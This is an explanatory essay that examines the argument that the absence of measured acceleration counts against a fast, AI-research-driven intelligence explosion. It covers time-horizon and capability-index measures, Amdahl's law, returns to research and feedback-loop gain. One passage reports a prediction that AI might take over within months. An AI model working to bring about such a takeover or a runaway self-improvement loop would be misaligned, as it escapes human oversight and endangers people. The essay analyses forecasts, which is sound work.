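# Missing acceleration as evidence about a takeoff driven by automated AI research

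## Background: what drives AI progress and how its pace is measured

AI developers use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. If AI comes to do all of that research, years of progress might happen in months. Some people doubt that such a takeoff will happen soon. They argue that AI already does part of the research, so if automating all of it would cause a takeoff, automating part of it should already make progress visibly faster. On this view, called the missing-acceleration argument, a lack of visible acceleration is evidence against a takeoff. The argument's strength depends on what goes into AI progress and on whether the usual measures could show an acceleration at all.

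### Compute, labour and data

An AI model learns by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until it handles its training data well. The amount of calculation this takes is its *training compute*. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, traces AI progress to two sources: more computing power, with more data to use it on, and better software. Developers get more computing power by spending more or buying better chips. "Software" covers nearly everything else, including the model's design, the training algorithm, methods for obtaining good data, and "scaffolding", the surrounding program that lets a model use tools or work through many steps.

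*Software progress* can be measured by how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, Forethought cites an estimate that efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Forethought settles on a doubling time of about six months after taking into account that the cost of running models fell faster.

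*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gains from software. If a developer uses four times as much training compute as it did a year ago, and its software has become four times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 16-fold. Its new model should be about as good as one trained with last year's methods and 16 times the compute. The conversion is rough because some advances let a model do something new, which is hard to express as a saving in compute. Forethought's example is the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, where extra training made the model much better at conversation.

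Software progress comes from researchers' labour and *experiment compute*. Researchers think of ideas, write the code and interpret the results, but they usually cannot tell whether an idea works without training and running models, often small ones. Experiment compute is the computing power used for these tests, as distinct from what the final training run uses. The quantity of data is grouped with training compute, while finding, cleaning or generating better data is research work and counts as software.

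### Partial and full automation

In its *Technical primer*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, reported in November 2026 that AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This is *partial automation*, in which AI does some of the work of AI research. Under *full automation*, AI does all of it, with no human needed.

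The boundary is hard to observe from outside, so forecasters use markers for it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This marker falls slightly short of full automation, since a company past that point might still gain something from keeping a few people.

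The better an AI system is, the more AI research it can take on, and the findings go into building a still better system. AISI calls this a potential feedback loop and adds that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

One such reason is that researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. Forethought treats the outcome as depending on whether this effect or the feedback is stronger. The *loop gain* measures this balance as the amount of further improvement that one unit of AI improvement causes through its effect on research. If the loop gain is 0.5, an improvement of 1 leads to a further 0.5, then 0.25, and the total approaches 2. If it is 1 or more, each round of improvement is at least as large as the last, and the process sustains itself.

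In a *fast takeoff*, the outcome that worries people most, years of progress at the earlier pace take months or less after AI research is automated. Forethought considers this plausible even with no new chips, but names two obstacles: limited computing power, which restricts how many experiments can run in parallel, and the months it can take to train each new generation of models.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

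"Speedup" can mean two different multiples. The *labour speedup* is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The *progress speedup* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI help, and it is normally much smaller.

Suppose a researcher spends ten days coding and analysing for each idea, and ten more waiting for a test to run on the available chips. If AI makes the researcher's own work ten times faster, that work takes one day but the wait is still ten, so the cycle falls from 20 days to 11 and ideas move through about 1.8 times as fast. The finished models speed up by less than that, because better software is only part of what improves them. The developer above doubled its effective compute four times in a year, twice through software and twice through more training compute. If its software now improves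 1.8 times as fast, it gets 3.6 doublings a year from software and still two from compute, or 5.6 in total instead of four. A labour speedup of ten has then produced a progress speedup of 1.4. The size of the gap depends on how well extra labour can substitute for experiment compute.

Measuring a speedup in progress also requires a baseline. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the two-part threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in the safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. First, capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than growth in compute or other inputs. The second part matters because a company that suddenly buys far more chips may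 double its pace with no help from AI. Conversely, if the supply of chips tightens while AI makes researchers more productive, the pace may stay level even though AI is contributing substantially.

### Fast, exponential and accelerating

"Fast", "exponential" and "accelerating" describe different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Progress is fast if a lot changes in a short time. It is exponential if the *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double, stays constant. It is accelerating, in the sense that matters for the missing-acceleration argument, only if the doubling time gets shorter.

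The table shows two quantities that start at 1 and first double after seven months. One keeps doubling every seven months. For the other, each doubling takes a month less than the one before.

| Size | Month reached if every doubling takes 7 months | Month reached if doublings take 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 |
| 8 | 21 | 18 |
| 16 | 28 | 22 |
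| 32 | 35 | 25 |

The middle column shows 32-fold growth in under three years, which is fast by almost any standard, but it shows no acceleration. The quantity adds more each month in absolute terms, as all exponential growth does, including that of a savings account at a fixed interest rate. The columns differ by one month after two doublings and by ten months after five.

Continuing the right-hand column gives a doubling time of two months, then one month, then zero, so the quantity would become infinite at month 28. No real quantity can do this, so some limit would have to take over first. Curves that reach infinity at a definite date are still useful for describing runaway growth. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, fits eight kinds of curve to capability data, including one of this type, a hyperbola. Other curves on its list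 accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date. More modestly, the doubling time could drop once, say from 14 months to seven, and then stay there, in which case progress would have sped up but would not still be speeding up.

### The time horizon

Testing for any of this requires a measure of capability that covers many years. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) seldom does, because models soon score close to 100% on it. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring the length of the tasks that a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from tasks that take a person about three seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script,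 to tasks that take up to 30 hours.

Skilled professionals then attempted most of the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 attempts that came to 2,529 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length, and for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI model made about eight attempts at each task. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's record:

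probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit gives values for *h* and β, where β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% *time horizon*. The task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter.

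A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever a professional does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the people METR timed were new to them, as a new hire or a contractor would be. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

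METR's graph plots each model's time horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. Every doubling takes up the same height, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, which was about seven months in the original paper. Acceleration would bend the line upward. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the exponential pattern comes from the data rather than the method, because release dates are not used to estimate the horizons.

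The measure is nearing the upper limit of its reliable range. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

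The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes the opposite approach and joins many existing benchmarks into one scale. This works because the benchmarks overlap, so together they can compare a range of models that no single benchmark separates. In Epoch AI's data, the small model Llama 2-7B solved 17% of the school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K benchmark, and the original GPT-4 solved 92%, which left little room to measure stronger models. On a harder set of competition problems, GPT-4 scored only 1%, while GPT-5 scored 87%. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still.

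Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into a formula:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α<sub>b</sub> × (C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer finds the values that together best reproduce all the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Neither this calculation nor the time horizon uses dates. The time horizon is measured in units of time, but this capability scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to these.

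Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party summary, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

A straight line on the ECI graph means that models gain the same number of points each year. This is consistent with exponential growth in time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well, and when the index was new, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that ratio, a gain of five points every seven months would correspond to a horizon that doubles every seven months. The steepness of the ECI line has no meaning by itself, but Epoch AI treats a change in steepness as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

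That reading assumes a point is worth the same amount everywhere on the scale. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disputes this for both measures. The spacing of ECI scores comes from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, without which the data can only rank the models. The time horizon has a similar weakness. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the graph.

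This is a serious problem for detecting acceleration, which requires comparing a recent gain with an earlier one at a different point on the scale. An uneven scale can show a change of pace when progress was steady, or hide a real one. Checking one measure against the other helps, but less than it would if they were fully independent, because both rely on tests that people designed with the models of the time in mind.

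## The argument, premise by premise

The missing-acceleration argument has five premises:

1. If AI did all of AI research, progress would become explosive.
2. The speedup rises smoothly with the share of the research that AI does.
3. AI already does a substantial share.
4. A speedup of the size this implies would show in measured trends.
5. No such speedup shows.

Therefore a fast takeoff soon is less likely.

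Most people who argue this way don't believe premise 1. They assume it for the sake of argument and combine it with premises 2 to 4 to predict that progress should be visibly faster by now. If it isn't, at least one assumption behind that prediction is false, and they think it is most likely the assumption that full automation would be explosive.

### Why a failed prediction is not a disproof

Suppose full automation would make progress ten times as fast, and AI now does half of the research. If the speedup rose in a straight line, from one with no automation to ten with full automation, progress today would be 5.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. That increase would be obvious, so a flat trend would be strong evidence against the tenfold figure. But the speedup could also rise along a smooth curve, staying below 1.2 until AI did nine-tenths of the work and then climbing steeply.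 In that case, the trend today would look flat whether or not an explosion lay ahead.

A flat trend is evidence against a coming takeoff only to the extent that it is more likely if no takeoff is coming than if one is. Similarly, the absence of a fever makes flu less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the illness may be at an early stage or the thermometer may be faulty. Anyone who thinks a takeoff is less likely because the trend is flat should also think it more likely if the trend bends upward.

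In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had found some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling. If those arguments were right, METR's 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. Instead, it was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than usual, with no very large jump, and Greenblatt revised the AGI forecast.

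This case differs slightly from the missing-acceleration argument because the speedup was expected to come from bigger training runs and more reinforcement learning (training by reward), not from automated researchers. But it shows a weakness in premise 5, which means little unless the person using it specifies how large a speedup should have appeared. Someone who expected a leap could count a 50% speedup as a missing acceleration, even though it is a visible acceleration relative to a constant doubling time.

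### Where the replies aim

The idea behind premise 1 goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described AI that improves its own intelligence and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned that automating AI research could trigger such an explosion. Premise 1 is stronger, because it says that automation would trigger one, and whether it would depends on the loop gain. In a research note from METR (2026), two researchers describe a paper they wrote with seven other economists, which works through simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. They wanted to find out whether to expect an acceleration on top of the rapid growth of the past five years.

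An objection to premise 1 supports the same conclusion as the missing-acceleration argument, so people who want to resist that conclusion have to dispute one of the other four premises.

The threshold reply is that the speedup does not rise smoothly, contrary to premise 2. On this view, little changes until AI can do nearly everything, because people remain the slowest step in research until then. But even a smooth rise may give little warning. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes early systems such as the coding model Codex speeding up research a little, and near-human systems speeding it up many times over. The early stages then take slightly less time than one would naively expect, and the later stages take much less.

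AI's progress in mathematics is a possible precedent for a sudden change. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that by the autumn of 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI to progress similarly in AI research because results there are similarly easy to check. Someone who had watched for a smooth rise in AI's usefulness to mathematicians would have had little time to react.

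Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, also doubts the link between automation and speed, but draws the opposite lesson. In a September 2026 note, he argues that delegating tasks to AI is different from automating them, that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress, let alone an explosion. The precedent is software engineering, where many teams have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify, so that even automating 100% of tasks would bring no sudden change. But full automation as premise 1 defines it includes that work, so his argument bears more on how soon full automation arrives than on what would happen afterwards.

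Premise 3 is that AI already does a substantial share of AI research, and the argument depends on when that began. AI has made small contributions for a decade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in 2026, lists a system that found better training algorithms in 2016 and one that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. Neither did nearly a substantial share of the work, so a flat trend in those years is almost no evidence about a takeoff. People who reply that AI was not yet useful enough apply the same reasoning to more recent years. The later AI became a serious help, the less time there has been for the predicted acceleration to show up.

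Two replies concern premise 4, that the speedup would show in measured trends. One is that trends respond late or are too noisy for a moderate change to stand out. The other is that computing power limits progress even when researchers work much faster. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) compares this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff and gives this second reply will find premise 1 harder to defend, because a compute shortage that keeps partial automation from having much visible effect may also weaken the effect of full automation.

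The last reply is that acceleration is no longer missing. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That disputes premise 5, but the acceleration also has to come from automated research. That same month, the blogger nostalgebraist accepted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's trend had steepened in late 2025, but noted that OpenAI's had steepened by a similar factor in 2024, when coding agents were not yet good enough to explain it. If a new way of training models to reason caused both changes, the acceleration is real but does not come from automated research.

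### Three conclusions that people run together

People use the missing-acceleration argument to support three different conclusions: that a fast takeoff won't happen soon, that it will never happen, and that a takeoff will come more slowly and be visible in advance.

| Conclusion | What it needs | Effect of a visible acceleration caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| No fast takeoff soon | Premises 2 to 5, which together count against premise 1 for AI of the near future | Weakens it |
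| No fast takeoff ever | The denial of premise 1 for all future AI | Weakens it a little, since progress can speed up without running away |
| A slower takeoff, visible in advance | Premises 2 and 4, and a milder form of premise 1 | Supports it |

A flat trend can at most show that the feedback is weak with current AI and current methods, which would make a fast takeoff soon less likely. It can't rule one out forever, because a few years of benchmark scores can't establish that the same causes would keep the feedback weak at every level of AI ability and with any amount of compute. People who think a takeoff will never happen usually rely on general facts about research rather than on trends.

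People who expect a slower takeoff believe that the pace of research will increase in measurable steps as AI takes over more of the work. They don't have to believe that the trend is flat now. Acceleration in 2026 would therefore support their view, but it would count against the prediction that no fast takeoff is coming soon. The two positions are easy to confuse because, as long as nothing is accelerating, both imply that a takeoff is not imminent.

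In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) makes a related distinction between direction and speed when describing a "superintelligence perspective" common among people who work on AI safety. Each of the perspective's claims, such as that AI will soon automate most AI research, combines the two. The missing-acceleration argument bears mainly on speed, so a person could accept it entirely and still expect AI to automate its own development over 20 years.

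### Continuity and the gradual takeoff

Much of the case for premise 2 comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first. That version would already transform the world and produce growth almost as fast as the more powerful AI would, so a sudden jump from ordinary life to superintelligence is unlikely.

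Christiano turned this into a prediction about the economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, reports his prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the most dramatic economic change in history, because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years.

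On this view, a gradual takeoff means that large effects arrive sooner. Christiano thought the disagreement was about what happens before powerful AI exists. He expected weaker systems to have changed the world radically by then, and thought that believers in a fast takeoff saw some factor that would make weaker systems far less useful. This is the original dispute over premise 2. None of it implies that a takeoff won't happen, and Christiano still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

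The words "slow" and "fast" also mislead here. A takeoff in which world output doubles in four years and then in one is slow by Christiano's test, but it is fast in the sense of the missing-acceleration argument if years of AI progress fit into a few months along the way. Christiano's later views confirm that continuity offers little comfort. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano predicted in November 2026 that very rapid progress would come very soon and that AI might take over within six to 12 months, and he called for a pause. World output had come nowhere near a four-year doubling by then. This may be consistent with the 2018 essay if AI research speeds up well before the wider economy, which needs factories and customers as well as ideas. In that case, economic growth would give little early warning.

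### Diminishing returns and no takeoff at all

AI researcher François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, reached a much stronger conclusion in a 2017 essay. He argued against the scenario in which a "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, starting a loop that soon leaves people behind. He concluded that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions stop self-improving systems from making exponential progress, and that in practice these systems improve linearly or along an S-shaped curve. Crivello quotes and disputes these conclusions in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet also argued that civilisation is a self-improving system and has been expanding its own intelligence at a roughly linear pace.

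In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet makes the same case from the history of science. The number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially, and they build on one another's results, yet he says scientific progress has stayed linear. He concludes that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. This is a missing-acceleration argument about science as a whole, where feedback has had centuries to speed up progress.

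Crivello replies that civilisation has already gone exponential, and that several of Chollet's points leave room for a future explosion even if they are correct. Scientific progress has no agreed unit, so whether it looks linear depends on what one counts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky asked whether Chollet's reasons supported his conclusion, on the principle that an invalid argument is unacceptable even for a true claim. He did not try to show that an explosion would happen.

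A small calculation shows why the argument from science falls short. Suppose each step of progress takes twice as much effort as the one before, and the total effort of human scientists doubles every year. Science then advances one step a year, which is Chollet's straight line. Now suppose AI does the research, and each step makes the AI workforce four times as productive. If the first step takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three. If each step made the workforce only 1.5 times as productive, each would take a third longer than the last. Diminishing returns are equally steep in all these cases, so the outcome depends on how much progress increases the supply of researchers. That effect was weak when the researchers were people, who took decades to raise and train.

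*Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, an undated essay, goes further than Chollet. It puts the chance of recursive self-improvement far below 0.01%, because every research field in history has run into diminishing returns. That figure is hard to defend, because no earlier field could copy its researchers and because the essay ends by advising readers to defer to future evidence, which hardly fits such certainty. Its claim that nothing suggests AI is remotely close to self-directed research is also out of date, since AISI reports that agents now test their own ideas in some projects. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* is more careful. It argues that improvements will become harder to find as AI learns to improve itself, so AI could speed up its own development without setting off a runaway process.

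### Naam's case that acceleration is not visible

The fullest recent statement of the missing-acceleration argument is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 27, 2026) by Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer who foresaw the fall in solar and battery costs well before most people. Naam (2026) agrees that AI already helps to improve itself, but argues that even fully autonomous self-improvement would not run away, because on the best current data the loop is several times too weak even to sustain itself.

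One section of the essay is titled "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration", but its web link reads "not seeing runaway acceleration". The link's claim is weaker, because a single lasting jump in pace would not be runaway acceleration. METR's later estimate for Anthropic contradicts only the title.

For evidence, Naam compares measured progress with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, and with time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. The essay also draws on OpenAI's data about how its own researchers use AI, and on an economic model of the feedback loop. Smith, who published the essay on the blog Noahpinion, sums up the case in four points:

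- AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Each gain in capability buys a smaller speedup than the last.
- Faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money.
- The rate of progress shows no sign of acceleration yet.

These points support one another less than they seem to. If AI can handle only short pieces of research, then premise 3 is doubtful, and even people who think full automation would be explosive should expect the lack of acceleration. Naam can still argue that full automation is a long way off, so a takeoff is not close. But that is a different argument, and the flat trend adds less to his case the more he relies on it.

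Naam concludes that current evidence doesn't point to a sudden explosion "anytime soon", which leaves open the possibility of one in later decades. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has, acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next", and asks for better data.

Some of that data soon appeared in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published on November 21. It uses figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. For the same models, horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

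This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, though 26.7 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because a horizon can be 100 times shorter and still double just as often. Naam's finding about OpenAI's internal horizon is more relevant, since it grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short period to judge from. At a constant doubling time of seven months, a horizon would grow to only about 1.5 times its length in that period.

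Naam mentions METR's finding of acceleration at Anthropic but gives it little weight, on the grounds that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Naam calls on the company to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. The complaint is fair, but without such data, Naam's strongest figures come from OpenAI and Google, while the main evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. The essay's addendum addresses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead.

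Other sceptics' arguments don't depend on a flat trend. *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that models are becoming central to AI development and that destabilising changes are coming within years. But it predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding more agents and compute also adds repetition and waste. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also summarises, say that AI progress has accelerated but still think an explosion is unlikely, because each unit of progress requires more research spending than the one before. Clear proof of a speedup would therefore refute the missing-acceleration argument but not theirs.

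## Thresholds: why partial automation might give little warning

Premise 2 of the missing-acceleration argument is that the speedup rises smoothly with the share of research AI does. This could be false for two reasons. People may remain the slowest step in research until AI can do nearly everything. The feedback from better AI to faster research may also have to reach a certain strength before progress can sustain itself. Both are called "thresholds", but a company could pass one without passing the other, and they differ in how much acceleration they can hide.

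### The remaining human tasks

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how far the remaining human tasks hold research back. Suppose a project would take people one year without AI. AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast. People still need 1 − *f* of a year for their part, and the AI needs *f*/*s* of a year for its own. The speedup *S* is the old time divided by the new time:

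*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, the AI's part shrinks towards nothing and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *f*).

| Share of work automated | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI is 100 times as fast | Limit for very fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | none |

The share of research automated is measured by the time the work would have taken people. If coding used to take a third of researchers' time, an AI that writes all the code has automated a third of the research, and research can speed up by a factor of at most 1.5.

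If the automated share rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, and AI works 100 times as fast as people, research runs at about twice its original speed after five years and about nine times after nine years. In the tenth year it reaches 100 times. More than nine-tenths of the gain comes in that final year, even though the automated share rises steadily throughout.

Full automation also arrives sooner than the pace so far suggests, because faster research brings forward the next stage of automation. Suppose each further tenth of the work takes the same amount of AI progress to automate, AI does its share of the work very quickly, and AI progress speeds up as much as research does. If going from no automation to full automation takes ten years, the first half of the work takes seven and a half years to automate and the last tenth takes about five weeks. This is an extreme case, since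 a labour speedup seldom carries over in full to AI progress, but it is the clearest version of the claim that partial automation gives little warning.

Even so, the remaining human tasks delay only very large speedups, such as a hundredfold one, until late in the process. In the same ten-year example, research is 1.5 times as fast more than four years before full automation, and twice as fast two and a half years before. If the whole process took three years, those warnings would come 16 months and nine months ahead.

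A sudden jump also depends on the last tasks being as easy to automate as the first. If AI halves the remaining human share every year, the automated share goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, and the maximum speedup doubles each year, from two to four to eight, with no late jump. This path seems likely if the last tasks, such as choosing which problems to work on, are the hardest. Someone who expects a sudden jump therefore has to explain why AI would automate these tasks quickly after being unable to for so long.

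### Substitution and review

Amdahl's law applies in full only if every project needs a fixed amount of every task. In practice, a team can often do more of one task to make up for doing less of another. A researcher with good judgement might pick one experiment out of 20, but if AI makes experiments easy to set up, a team with worse judgement could run all 20.

Economists often use a formula in which tasks can partly replace one another, and the speedup is then *s* raised to the power *f*. If AI is 100 times as fast as people, automating half of the work gives a speedup of ten instead of two, and automating 90% gives 63 instead of nine. If research worked like this, automating half of it would make it much faster, and a flat trend would be strong evidence against a takeoff. Real research probably falls somewhere between the two formulas. Extra experiments can replace some judgement about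 which idea will work, but they can't settle what a new model should be good at.

Automation can also create work for people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses the term "operational closure" for the fraction of AI's potential contribution that survives evaluation and integration and reaches the next system. Human review, limited capacity for experiments and the need to run code securely can all reduce this fraction, and may reduce it further as AI produces more.

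Suppose AI takes over 90 hours of a 100-hour project, but people then spend 15 hours checking its output. They now work 25 hours instead of ten, so the speedup is at most four, not ten. If the company later trusts the AI enough to drop the checks, the speedup can jump to ten even if the AI has not improved. Review can therefore limit acceleration until the company drops it, and an outsider who follows only benchmark scores could not anticipate the sudden jump.

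Some people who take a fast takeoff seriously still expect AI progress to speed up visibly beforehand. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates software progress after full automation, with computing power held fixed. Its median assumption is that full automation initially makes software progress eight times as fast. But it warns that if full automation would speed up software progress 30-fold, earlier systems may already have sped it up tenfold and used up many of the easy improvements.

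One variant of the simulation includes these earlier systems. AI starts by adding 10% to the pace of software progress, and the boost grows linearly over five years. If it were growing towards an eightfold speedup, software progress would be about two and a half times as fast after one year. This linear growth follows from Forethought's assumption that the boost comes from exponentially growing compute, so the variant isn't evidence that the run-up will be gradual, but it does show that a gradual run-up is compatible with a fast takeoff. The chance of packing at least three years of AI progress into one is 59%, about the same as in the main simulation. The chance of packing ten years into one rises from about 17% to 32%, mostly because Forethought gave the variant more favourable starting values.

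### The returns parameter

What happens after full automation depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forethought measures this with *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last, *r* is 1. If it takes three times as much, *r* is about 0.6, and if it takes 1.5 times as much, *r* is about 1.7.

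Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software is like doubling the number of researchers. In Forethought's toy example, the first doubling of software takes two months. If *r* is 0.6, the next two take three months and four and a half months, so progress slows. If *r* is 1.7, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the level of software would become infinite after eight months if nothing intervened.

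A value of *r* below 1 rules out a runaway but not a period of very fast progress. In Forethought's example, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, even though each doubling takes 35% longer than the last.

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Epoch AI found a central value of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central values elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard type. Forethought started from the figure for image recognition and adjusted it step by step to fit a software takeoff:

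| Adjustment | Running estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, unadjusted | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't find easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

Forethought estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and puts the probability that progress would at first accelerate after full automation at about 60%. The second row of the table doubles the estimate, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that step, the final figure would be about 0.6, and the feedback would fade. The evidence is good enough to take a runaway seriously, but not to establish whether *r* is above or below 1.

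### How growth changes as the feedback loop strengthens

Under partial automation, better software adds less to research than it would under full automation. Let *φ* be the percentage by which research input rises when software improves by 1%. It is 0 if AI contributes nothing and 1 if research input grows in step with software. Suppose research input also grows at a rate *n* for outside reasons, such as hiring. When growth is steady, two relations hold:

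growth of software = *r* × growth of research input

growth of research input = *n* + *φ* × growth of software

Putting the second into the first gives

growth of software = *rn* / (1 − *rφ*)

Without feedback, software would grow at the rate *rn*. Feedback multiplies that rate by 1/(1 − *rφ*), where *rφ* is the loop gain. The table uses Forethought's median value of *r*, 1.2.

| *φ* | Loop gain | Growth compared with no feedback |
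|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 25 |
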